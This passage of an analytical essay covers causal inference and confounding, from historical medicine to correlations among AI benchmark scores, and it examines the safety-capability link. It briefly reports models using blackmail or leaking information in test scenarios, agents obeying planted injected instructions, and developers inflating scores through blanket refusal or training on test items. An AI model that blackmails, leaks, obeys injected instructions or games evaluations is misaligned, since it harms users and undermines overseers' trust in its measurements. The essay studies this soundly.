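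Critics of the thesis point to doctors who seem to have identified causes without knowing the mechanism. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at a maternity clinic in Vienna, made staff wash their hands in a chlorine solution after dissecting corpses. The share of mothers who died at the clinic fell from about 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848. Semmelweis didn't know about germs. A century earlier, the naval surgeon James Lind gave each of six pairs of sailors with scurvy a different treatment. The pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest, and chemists didn't identify vitamin C until around 1930. Even Fisher praised Snow for tracing cholera to contaminated water without knowing that an organism caused it.

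Deaths fell so much straight after Semmelweis introduced hand washing that doctors already had good reason to wash their hands. Most rejected his conclusion until germ theory explained it, and one could object that he therefore hadn't really established it. But their rejection doesn't show that his evidence was poor.

Defenders of the thesis, including Phyllis Illari, have a better reply. They require only evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. Semmelweis had some evidence of this kind, because a colleague had died of a similar illness after a scalpel cut him during an autopsy. Cancer researchers had some too, because painting tobacco tar on the skin of mice had produced tumours, although critics complained that animal studies gave inconsistent results.

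This weaker version of the thesis is easier to defend, but it requires much less. If a well-run experiment rules out chance, bias and confounding, its result is itself evidence that some mechanism connects the treatment to the outcome. Evidence from animals or autopsies is then one way to rule out confounding, and it may be unnecessary if the experiment is large enough.

Whether a mechanism is necessary also depends on the claim. Cox and Wermuth distinguish three notions of causality, and only one requires an account of the process that produced the result. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a claim about intervention, so it can be true and well supported even if the mechanism is unknown.

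Knowing the mechanism is most useful when people want to apply a result somewhere new. Lind's trial showed that oranges and lemons cured scurvy, but not which substance in them did so. In the nineteenth century the Royal Navy switched from lemons to West Indian limes, which are also acidic but contain much less vitamin C, and scurvy returned on some polar expeditions.

However, demanding every detail of a mechanism can postpone a conclusion indefinitely. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* quotes British American Tobacco telling the US Congress in 2003, more than half a century after Doll and Hill's first study, that the "mechanism of causation" had not been scientifically established.

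### Why the inference about smoking was strong

The size of the association made a hidden trait unlikely, but a large association can also come from how researchers recruit people. The statistician Joseph Berkson suspected that the nonsmokers in the follow-up studies were unusually healthy when they joined. If so, the gap between smokers and nonsmokers should have narrowed as that initial advantage wore off. Zwahlen reports that Cornfield and colleagues found that the association with lung cancer grew stronger instead.

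Finding the association in many populations, including London hospital patients, British doctors and American men, also helped, because the studies had different weaknesses. Patients who already had cancer might have misremembered their smoking, but people who described their habits years before falling ill couldn't have made the same mistake. Fisher was wrong to treat this agreement as mere repetition, but it is a better answer to biased recruitment or faulty memory than to his genetic hypothesis. A gene that caused both smoking and cancer could do so in every country.

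Quitting changes whether a person smokes but not their genes, so people who quit provided a different kind of evidence. Burney reported that their risk of lung cancer fell, most of all among those who had stopped at least ten years earlier. People who chose to quit might have differed genetically from those who continued, but Fisher's hypothesis could explain this pattern only if people who had quit long ago also differed genetically from those who had quit recently.

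According to Cox and Wermuth, the statistician William Cochran once asked Fisher how to make a causal conclusion from observational data more convincing, and Fisher answered, "Make your theories elaborate." One way to do this is to draw many different predictions from a causal claim and test each one. If smoking causes lung cancer, heavier smokers should have more of it, quitters should have less as the years pass, and the disease should become more common some decades after smoking does. The genetic hypothesis could explain the first two findings only with further assumptions about which genes lead people to smoke heavily or to quit, and it couldn't explain the third.

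## Which features of AI systems vary together, and why?

Possible common causes are easy to find in AI models, because most of what evaluators measure varies together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of coding, and 0.68 for two from different categories, such as coding and mathematics. A mathematics test therefore typically predicts how models will rank at coding nearly as well as another coding test does. If long reasoning correlates with success at office work, it probably correlates with skill at mathematics and coding too, and any of these could explain the success.

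### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis condenses many correlated scores into a few new ones. The analyst usually rescales every benchmark to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first component. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components. The squared weights in each component must add up to 1, because otherwise scaling up the weights would always increase the variance.

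If two benchmarks correlate 0.7, the first component is in effect their average and accounts for 85% of the variance. The second is the difference between them and accounts for the other 15%. More generally, if K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the variance is:

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

A large first component therefore just means that the correlations are high, and isn't separate evidence that they have a single cause. Its share of the variance also depends on the number of benchmarks. If every correlation is 0.7, the share is 85% for two benchmarks, 76% for five and 71% for 39, so percentages from different studies are hard to compare. Factor analysis, a related method, differs mainly in setting aside the variation specific to each benchmark before looking for what the benchmarks share.

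### How large is the general factor?

According to *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post by Epoch AI, the first principal component explains about half the variance in the scores behind Epoch's capabilities index, which combines 39 benchmarks. All the benchmarks listed for this component have positive weights of similar size, so it resembles an overall average. A much weaker second component has positive weights for tasks in which the model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weights for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This component explained barely more variance than the second component of random data.

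In other studies, the general factor explains a larger share of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that a single factor explained 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks. In tests of human intelligence, the first component typically explains 40 to 60%.

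Krakauer argues that the general factor has since weakened. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among models released after that, when developers began to sell models trained to reason at length. But the last group has only four models, which is too few to tell whether the factor weakened. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks had nothing in common. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores in the group of seven, one shuffle in 20 still gave a first component of 64% or more.

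Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the 19 models' scores and correlated what remained of the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. He concludes that abilities trade off against one another once the general factor is removed. However, the arithmetic alone would produce this average. Because the benchmarks had almost equal weights, each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, and five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. For example, competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated 0.59, which suggests that they share something the other three tests don't.

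The method of analysis can also change how many factors appear. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 sets of reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. One factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance when the scores were analysed as reported. When the scores were transformed to allow for the S-shaped relationship between ability and score, the largest factor accounted for only 41%, and a second for nearly as much.

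The results also depend on which benchmarks are used. The *ADELE technical blog* objects that these studies cover too little of what models do, and that Epoch AI's post relied mostly on tests of reasoning and mathematics. It also argues that a model with only one to three underlying abilities couldn't have the jagged profile of strengths and weaknesses that real models have. This argument is weaker, because if one component explains half the variance, the other half could still produce a jagged profile.

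### Safety is not one trait

Safety scores are less uniform. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied a method from educational testing to eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory treats each prompt as an exam question and estimates the probability that a model gives the response the benchmark rewards:

Pr(rewarded response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

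Here θ is the model's level on whatever the benchmark measures, b is the difficulty of the prompt, and a is how sharply the prompt separates models with θ above b from those with θ below it. A model with θ equal to b gives the rewarded response half the time.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated θ for 134 models on each benchmark and then looked for common factors. A single factor accounted for 47% of the variance and fitted the data poorly, while three accounted for 77%. They named these three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm". Refusal strictness was almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but correlated with contextual harm at 0.65. The third factor is less certain because some of their statistical criteria indicated only two, though all indicated more than one.

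Some safety scores are negatively correlated with each other. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations of −0.67 to −0.77. A developer could raise a model's score on the refusal tests by making it refuse almost everything. A correlation between "safety" and some outcome therefore depends on how the analyst chose and weighted the benchmarks in the safety score.

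### Why do capabilities rise together?

Epoch AI's post describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves the model at all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of it. A company with more money and staff then makes a model that is better at everything, even if learning to write code doesn't make the model better at chemistry.

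The post treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But a mixture of the two worlds, with one broad ability and some specialized training on top, would fit just as well.

Training data could also explain why abilities vary together. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, but models differ in how much of it they learn from and how well their developers filter it. These differences matter because data that every model shared equally couldn't explain why some models score higher than others. The internet mixes law, programming and medicine, so a model that trains on more of it practises all three. Model size may have a similar effect, since a larger network can store more about every subject. When Kearns adjusted for size, the average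 correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore seems to account for part of the correlation, but it could do so by raising one ability or many.

The simplest explanation for correlated test scores is that later models are better at almost everything. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47% of the variance in scores on a test of school mathematics and 72% on a test of graduate-level science, which means the scores correlate with date at about 0.69 and 0.85. Wright's rule multiplies these correlations, so the shared trend alone would make the two tests correlate at nearly 0.6. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks whose results span many years will correlate more highly for this reason. One of its benchmarks has scores for models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank the oldest below the newest.

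When Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from each benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All the correlations remained positive, so steady improvement over time can't fully explain them. Krakauer calls the 77% genuine and the other 13 percentage points inflation, but this assumes that the trend is unrelated to a general ability. If newer models do better because one underlying ability has improved, removing the trend removes part of that ability's effect. Date is also only a stand-in for things that changed over time, such as computing power, data and training methods.

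Scoring can also create correlations. Many benchmarks use one AI model to judge the answers of others. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a model marking others against its own answers overrated those less accurate than itself, especially if they came from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Two benchmarks with the same judge could therefore favour the same models even if they tested unrelated skills.

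### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have argued about a similar pattern for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general intelligence, g, as the cause. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that tests would correlate even without a single cause if the mind consisted of many independent abilities and each test drew on a large number of them.

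Both accounts can produce the same correlations. On Spearman's account, if each benchmark correlates 0.84 with g and nothing else connects them, any two will correlate about 0.7 (0.84 × 0.84). On Thomson's account, if there are 1,000 independent, equally important skills and each benchmark draws on 700 of them at random, two benchmarks will share 490 skills on average, so they'll also correlate about 0.7 (490/700). Principal component analysis would find the same large first component in both cases.

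According to a third theory, mutualism, abilities start out separate and help one another grow. For AI, this would mean that practice at coding makes a model better at logic, which makes it better at mathematics. Correlations across finished models can't distinguish this from the other two theories either.

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical pattern, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes it. The pattern is well established in both people and AI models, but it doesn't show that the capacity exists. In the equation for each benchmark score, 0.84F + U, the common factor F could be an ability, a training budget or a release date. Changing one thing would have different effects depending on what F is. For example, training a model only on code should improve its law exam results if coding exercises a general ability, but not if the two skills only share a budget.

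Epoch AI's post also suggests testing whether a benchmark of an unusual skill that isn't in the training data correlates with the general component. In the contingent world, it shouldn't, because no developer would have worked on that skill. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for a model.

### Models are relatives

Most statistical formulas assume that every case is independent, but AI models are often related. Developers reuse data and methods from one model to the next. Others download a base model and release altered versions of it. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, so the trained model can inherit traits from both the other model and its own base model. DeepSeek, for example, made some of its R1-Distill models by training Meta's Llama models on answers from its own R1.

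Related models tend to behave alike. *LLM DNA* (2025) describes a family tree of models built only from their behaviour, using a method that biologists use for species. Models from the same series, such as Llama 3, were consistently close together on the tree. Kim and colleagues found that on one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On a larger leaderboard, this agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same basic architecture.

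More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An analyst who sorts models by company may therefore miss some relationships.

When a dataset includes many related AI models, it contains fewer independent observations than its size suggests. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call this problem pseudo-replication. Their paper, *AI Cartography*, analyses more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard, many of which were retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. The submitter's identity accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, compared with 4% for the model's architecture.

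A standard formula gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent cases that would provide as much information. If n models fall into clusters of average size m, and models in the same cluster correlate at ρ, then:

Effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a study has 18 models from eight developers, an average of 2.25 each, and that models from the same developer correlate at 0.6. The effective sample size is 18/(1 + 1.25 × 0.6), or about 10. If models from the same developer were identical, the effective size would be 8, the number of developers. If they were no more alike than models from different developers, it would be 18.

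A correlation of 0.55 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level with 18 independent models, where the threshold is about 0.47, but not with ten, where it is about 0.63. The formula strictly applies to averages. For a correlation between a trait and an outcome, the loss is this large when all of a developer's models share the same value of the trait, and smaller when the trait varies within each developer. Clusters of unequal size, which are normal in AI, make the loss larger.

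Common origins can also create correlations among AI models, as Darwin noticed they do among species. The five models with the most Claudiness are good at agentic tasks and weaker at hard mathematics, but all five reflect the priorities of one company, so they are poor evidence that improving a model's agentic skill makes it worse at mathematics.

One remedy is to compare only models built on the same base model. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) treats the base model as a confounder and adjusts for it before estimating how capabilities affect one another. This removes whatever the base model contributes equally to all the models built on it, but not the effects of differences in later training that improve several abilities at once. It is also of little use for models whose developers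 don't reveal which base model they started from.

### Which models get released

Outsiders usually see only the models that companies release, and this selection can create correlations, just as Pearson found that survival can. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that safety scores already inform release decisions, and capability surely does too. Capability and safety can then seem opposed, as speed and accuracy did among the developer's released models. For example, a company might build models in which capability and safety are independent, with half of the models capable and half safe. If it scraps the models that are neither, the correlation between capability and safety is −0.5 among the rest.

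The result is similar when the traits vary on a gradual scale. If both follow independent bell curves and the company releases the half of its models with the highest total of capability and safety, the correlation among released models is about −0.47. If the company instead sets a separate minimum for each trait, no correlation appears. If it demands more safety from more capable models, releasing only those that score higher on safety than on capability on the same scale, the correlation is about +0.47. The same independent traits can therefore seem to conflict, to be unrelated or to support each other, depending on a release rule that outsiders seldom know. If researchers adjust safety scores for capability using only released models, the adjusted scores can contain the same bias.

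Selection also affects which results become public. Kearns cites research showing that companies' selective reporting distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. If companies publish only a model's good results, the model may look more uniformly strong than it is.

### Prediction without a cause

Despite these problems, researchers can still use the correlations to predict. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) did so in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, using models that other people had already trained. Scaling laws are formulas for how performance improves as developers use more computing power. Researchers had usually derived them by training many models of different sizes, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues instead collected the benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families.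 The first principal component of these scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together accounted for about 97%.

Their method has two steps. For a model in family f, trained with an amount of computing power C, each component score S follows:

S = θ_f × log(C) + ν_f

The values of θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more capability from the same computing power. A second equation, the same for every family, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert the component scores into performance on a harder task. With this method, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from data on weaker models alone.

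The prediction only requires that the relationship between simple benchmarks and agent tasks be the same in new models as in old ones. Nobody has to know whether S is a single ability, a collection of skills or the result of a large budget, just as a biologist could forecast the lizards' leg length without knowing that selection acted on body size. But if a developer trained a model on the simple benchmarks' questions, S would rise without the model necessarily becoming a better agent, and the forecast would be too high.

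Researchers have since tried to improve on the 2024 method of Ruan and colleagues. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) allows for systematic differences between model families and for correlations among benchmarks. Kearns built a version that includes model size and allows for measurement error, then tested whether it could predict the best scores on a set of tasks from the rest of the data. Its average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' method and 3.56 for model size alone. It did better than their method on 12 of 19 sets of tasks, but the difference in average error could be due to chance.

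Such relationships can easily change. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined predictions of task performance based on how well smaller models predict text. Performance closely followed the expected straight line in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that training on the tested tasks can make performance look more predictable while confounding comparisons over time. If newer models have had more of this training, part of their apparent progress comes from practising the tested tasks.

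## Does adjusting for general capability remove the confounding?

Many traits of AI models rise with general capability, so an obvious remedy for confounding is to measure capability and adjust for it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure how closely safety scores follow capability. They worried about "safetywashing", in which a developer trains a larger model, sees its safety scores rise along with its other scores, and advertises the result as progress on safety.

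Their method had three steps. They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and a range of safety benchmarks. They then computed the first principal component of the capability benchmarks, which accounted for about 71% of the variance, and used it to give each model a capability score. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, after converting every benchmark so that higher meant safer. Some of their results were:

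| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
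| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated 0.675 with one another on average, so Ren and colleagues considered a safety benchmark with a similar correlation to capability hardly distinct from them. Around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. Tests of factual or moral knowledge tended to have high correlations, while tests of behaviour had low or negative ones, but Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation.

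The scoring formula can also decide whether a benchmark follows capability. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration across chat models. One of them, the Brier score, correlated 0.955 with accuracy, and the other, the root mean square calibration error, only 0.20. If c is the model's stated confidence and p is the share of answers that are correct at that confidence, then:

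Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is equally well calibrated, but its score is 0.24, which is worse because lower is better.

Ren and colleagues took a high correlation between a benchmark's scores and capability as a sign that the benchmark mainly measures capability. The correlation alone can't show this, because a company with a large budget might make its models more capable and also pay for separate safety training. Ren and colleagues' results count against this explanation for at least one benchmark, TruthfulQA. Its scores still correlated 0.70 with capability among base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into chat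 assistants.

Later work supports the finding that some safety scores are only weakly correlated with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents behave dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and capability. It measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Ren and colleagues had classed Chatbot Arena as an alignment benchmark and found that its ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with their own capability score. If the rating is related to safety only through capability, the correlation between safety and that score would be about 0.16 (0.10/0.62), which is still weak.

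### The 2026 audit of agent benchmarks

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful multi-step tasks. Wang and colleagues ran the official code and scoring rules on up to 22 models from nine developers. Eighteen models had usable results on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, but only five on AgentDojo.

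To measure capability, they averaged each model's standardized scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They gave every model the same questions under the same conditions instead of using the developers' published scores.

The correlation between recognising harmless records in R-Judge and behaving safely on AgentHarm depends on which models are included. It was −0.64 among the first seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 among all 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Leaving out a single developer's models could move the 18-model correlation to anywhere between −0.22 and +0.39.

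The link with capability was just as unstable. The share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless correlated 0.85 with MMLU among the first nine models and 0.16 among 20. The correlation also depended on the scoring rule. In the same 20 models, MMLU correlated 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success on harmless and unsafe records. R-Judge's official measure, F1, can reward a model for calling every record unsafe. It combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527) = 0.69, which beats five of the 21 models with valid results.

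Wang and colleagues then compared the safety scores with results from other tests, including success on 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a test of conversational agents. Capability correlated +0.60 with success on these tasks. After adjustment for capability, the correlations between safety and task success were −0.09 for R-Judge (using the share of harmless records recognised), +0.16 for InjecAgent and −0.23 for AgentHarm. None was statistically significant.

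But these results don't show that safety and task success are unrelated. The 95% interval for AgentHarm, for example, ran from −0.79 to +0.23. With 18 models, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.62 or larger. The worked example's correlation of 0.56 between reasoning length and success is below that threshold.

Capability had the opposite relationship with safety in fictional scenarios where a model could use blackmail or leak information. More capable models did so more often, and the correlation between capability and safety was −0.44. When Wang and colleagues expanded the comparison to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16 (95% interval −0.54 to +0.22). They couldn't rule out that the change was due to chance.

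If both signs are right, confounding by capability can make a trait look helpful or harmful, depending on the outcome. Suppose a trait is more common in capable models but has no effect on anything. An analyst who ignored capability would wrongly conclude that the trait improves task success and makes blackmail more likely.

Adjusting for capability also left large differences between developers. Among models with similar capability scores, safety in the blackmail and leaking scenarios was 0.99 for OpenAI's o3-mini, 0.70 for Grok-4.3 and 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3. More capable models tended to be safer within OpenAI and Anthropic, but less safe within Mistral and Qwen. These trends rest on only four to eight models per company. Differences in how companies train their models could therefore still confound a comparison between equally capable ones.

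### What an imperfect measure leaves behind

MMLU and GPQA test knowledge but not planning or tool use, so their average is only a proxy for the capability agents need. Adjusting for a proxy usually removes only part of the confounding.

In the worked example, capability (C) correlates 0.8 with reasoning length (T) and 0.7 with success (Y), and length has no effect. Adjusting for C reduces the correlation between T and Y from 0.56 to zero. Now suppose the evaluator has only a proxy, P, which correlates 0.8 with C and is related to T and Y only through C. By Wright's rule, P correlates 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with T and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 with Y. After adjustment for P, the partial correlation between T and Y is:

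(0.56 − 0.64 × 0.56) / √((1 − 0.64²)(1 − 0.56²)) = 0.2016 / 0.6366 ≈ 0.32

After adjusting for capability, the evaluator still finds that longer reasoning is correlated with success, because P captures only some of the variation in C. A proxy that correlated with C at 0.9 would leave a partial correlation of 0.20, and one at 0.95 would leave 0.11. Collecting more models wouldn't remove the false effect. A partial correlation of 0.32 wouldn't be statistically significant with 18 independent models, but it would be with 100, so the effect would look well established.

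Nobody can observe how closely a benchmark follows true capability, but the correlations between benchmarks help estimate it. If two benchmarks measure capability equally well and correlate only because of it, each one's correlation with capability is the square root of their correlation with each other. Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories would then imply a correlation with capability of about 0.82. An average of two such benchmarks would correlate 0.90 with capability, and an average of 12 would correlate 0.98, leaving a false partial correlation of only 0.05. But averaging cancels only the errors that differ between benchmarks, so an average of 12 exams would still not measure how well a model uses tools.

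An analyst who knew how accurate the proxy was could correct for its error. Dividing the proxy's correlations of 0.64 and 0.56 by its accuracy of 0.8 gives capability's true correlations, 0.8 and 0.7, and the partial correlation becomes zero. But the correction is sensitive to the assumed accuracy. If the analyst assumed 0.75 instead, the partial correlation would be −0.22, and longer reasoning would look harmful.

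### When capability should not be adjusted for

Adjusting for capability can be a mistake even when it is measured perfectly, because capability may be a mediator rather than a common cause. If extra training on worked solutions raises success only by making a model more capable, an analyst who compares equally capable models would conclude that the training did nothing.

The order of events helps to distinguish these cases. A user chooses a reasoning setting after training is over, so the setting can't affect the capability the model already had. A training method can change that capability, so an analyst who wants the method's total effect should adjust for the capability the model had before the method was applied, if anyone measured it.

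Capability can also be part of what a safety test measures. To ignore a planted instruction on purpose, an agent must first recognise it, which takes skill. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a shift from defining safety as refusing harmful questions to also counting helpfulness, such as explaining why the model can't fulfil a request. A model needs some ability to do that well, so adjusting for capability would remove part of what the test is meant to measure.

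A model can also score as safe because it lacks ability. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails looks safer than one that succeeds. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, the small model Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm and had the second-lowest GPQA score. It also labelled 96% of R-Judge's harmless records as unsafe.

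InjecAgent has a similar problem with unusable answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave valid output on only 116 of 300 items and resisted the planted instructions in 32% of those. Its score would be 74% if invalid outputs all counted as safe, and 12% if they all counted as successful attacks. More capable models produced valid output more often, so how a benchmark treats invalid output affects how closely its scores correlate with capability. In this audit, the treatment of invalid output changed the size of the adjusted correlations but not the main conclusions.

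These are problems of construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Kearns writes that construct validity requires tests of the same thing to correlate with one another (convergent validity) and to correlate less with tests of different things (discriminant validity). The audit has one clear example of convergent validity. After adjustment for capability, AgentHarm correlated 0.72 with a test of whether models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Since both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, Wang and colleagues don't treat this correlation as evidence that AgentHarm measures safety in general.

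A measure of capability also needs construct validity. When Kearns fitted a standard factor model to the scores of 4,395 AI models on reasoning tasks, model size accounted for about 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. Kearns concludes that this factor is a proxy for size, but the evidence is mixed. Size left more than half of the variation unexplained, and the factor lost its dominance once Kearns allowed for the S-shaped relationship between ability and score, even when the statistical model did not include size. Adding size improved the measures of fit that penalise complexity but slightly worsened the others.

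If general scores mostly reflect size, adjusting for them amounts to comparing models of similar size. That would remove confounding by size but not by data quality or safety training. Differences in these could explain why equally capable models from different developers behaved so differently in the audit.

Adjustment is also unnecessary for anyone who only needs a prediction, such as a hospital choosing the safer of two finished models. But a researcher who wants to know whether a safety method works has to separate the method's effect from the benefits of a larger model.

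To address the researcher's problem, Ren and colleagues recommended that developers of new safety benchmarks report how strongly scores correlate with capability and, where possible, design the benchmarks to avoid that correlation. A low correlation isn't evidence of quality, as they acknowledge, because a benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation of about zero. Adjusting an existing score for capability also increases the share of its variance that is due to chance. If a score correlates 0.82 with capability, as ETHICS does, adjustment removes about 67% of its variance. If 10% of the original variance was due to chance, chance makes up about 30% of what remains.

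### How strong would a confounder have to be?

When a perfect adjustment is impossible, a sensitivity analysis can still help. In *Making sense of sensitivity*, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) developed the robustness value, a counterpart to the E-value for linear regression. It is the share of the trait's variance that a confounder would have to explain, along with the same share of the outcome variance that the trait doesn't explain, to reduce the estimated effect to zero. If the analyst has adjusted for other variables, both shares are of the variance left after that adjustment.

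The calculation needs only the correlation between trait and outcome, r, or their partial correlation if there are other variables in the regression:

f² = r² / (1 − r²)

RV = ½ (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

For the correlation of 0.56 between reasoning length and success, f² is 0.3136/0.6864 = 0.457, and the robustness value is about 0.49. A confounder would remove the correlation if it explained about 49% of the variance in reasoning length and 49% of the remaining variance in success, but could not if it explained less than 49% of both.

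General capability can account for the whole correlation without explaining 49% of both the variance in reasoning length and the variance in success that reasoning length leaves unexplained. In the worked example, it explains 64% of the first but only 26% of the second, and its strong link with reasoning length makes up for its weaker link with success. A strong link with success can't always make up for a weak link with reasoning length. Even a confounder that explained all of the remaining variance in success would have to explain at least 31% of the variance in reasoning length, which means a correlation with reasoning length of at least 0.56.

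In real data, capability seems to correlate strongly enough with some traits to explain a correlation of 0.56 between the trait and an outcome. Its correlations with ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores are above 0.8, well over the minimum of 0.56. Its correlations with Discrim-Eval and MACHIAVELLI scores are 0.33 and −0.50, so capability as Ren and colleagues measured it could not fully explain a correlation of 0.56 between either score and an outcome.

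The link between capability and the outcome is harder to judge. In the audit, measured capability correlated 0.60 with task success. If a trait correlated 0.8 with capability and 0.56 with success, adjusting for capability would reduce its estimated effect from 0.56 to 0.22 standard deviations. But the audit's measure was a proxy. If it correlated 0.9 with true capability, true capability would correlate 0.67 with success (0.60/0.9), and the remaining effect would be about 0.07. The figure of 0.60 comes from 20 models, so the true value could easily be somewhat higher, in which case the adjustment would remove the trait's apparent benefit entirely.

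The robustness value doesn't depend on the number of models. Cinelli and Hazlett also give a stricter version that allows for chance error by measuring how much confounding would make the result statistically insignificant. For a correlation of 0.56, a confounder that explained 12% of the variance in each variable would be enough with 18 independent models, as would one that explained 38% with 100.

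A percentage is easier to interpret when compared with a measured confounder. In *sensemakr*, a guide to software for these calculations, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett use a study of whether people injured in attacks on their villages in Darfur became more willing to make peace. The attackers had little information about individuals but targeted women, so a researcher could argue that no hidden confounder was as closely linked to injury as gender. The software then calculates how much bias a confounder could cause if it were as strong as gender, or several times as strong. An AI evaluator might similarly argue that no hidden feature of training affects reasoning length and success as much as model size does.

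This comparison is less reliable when the hidden confounder is correlated with the measured one. *Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias* (2023) explains why the method must assume they are uncorrelated, and *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) reports that earlier methods can give wrong conclusions about robustness when they are correlated. Data quality and model size are probably correlated, since a developer that can afford larger models can usually afford better data. An evaluator can avoid this problem by considering only the part of data quality that model size doesn't predict, but outsiders rarely know enough about the training data to judge how strong a confounder that part is.

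## What do experiments on AI systems show that comparisons between them cannot?

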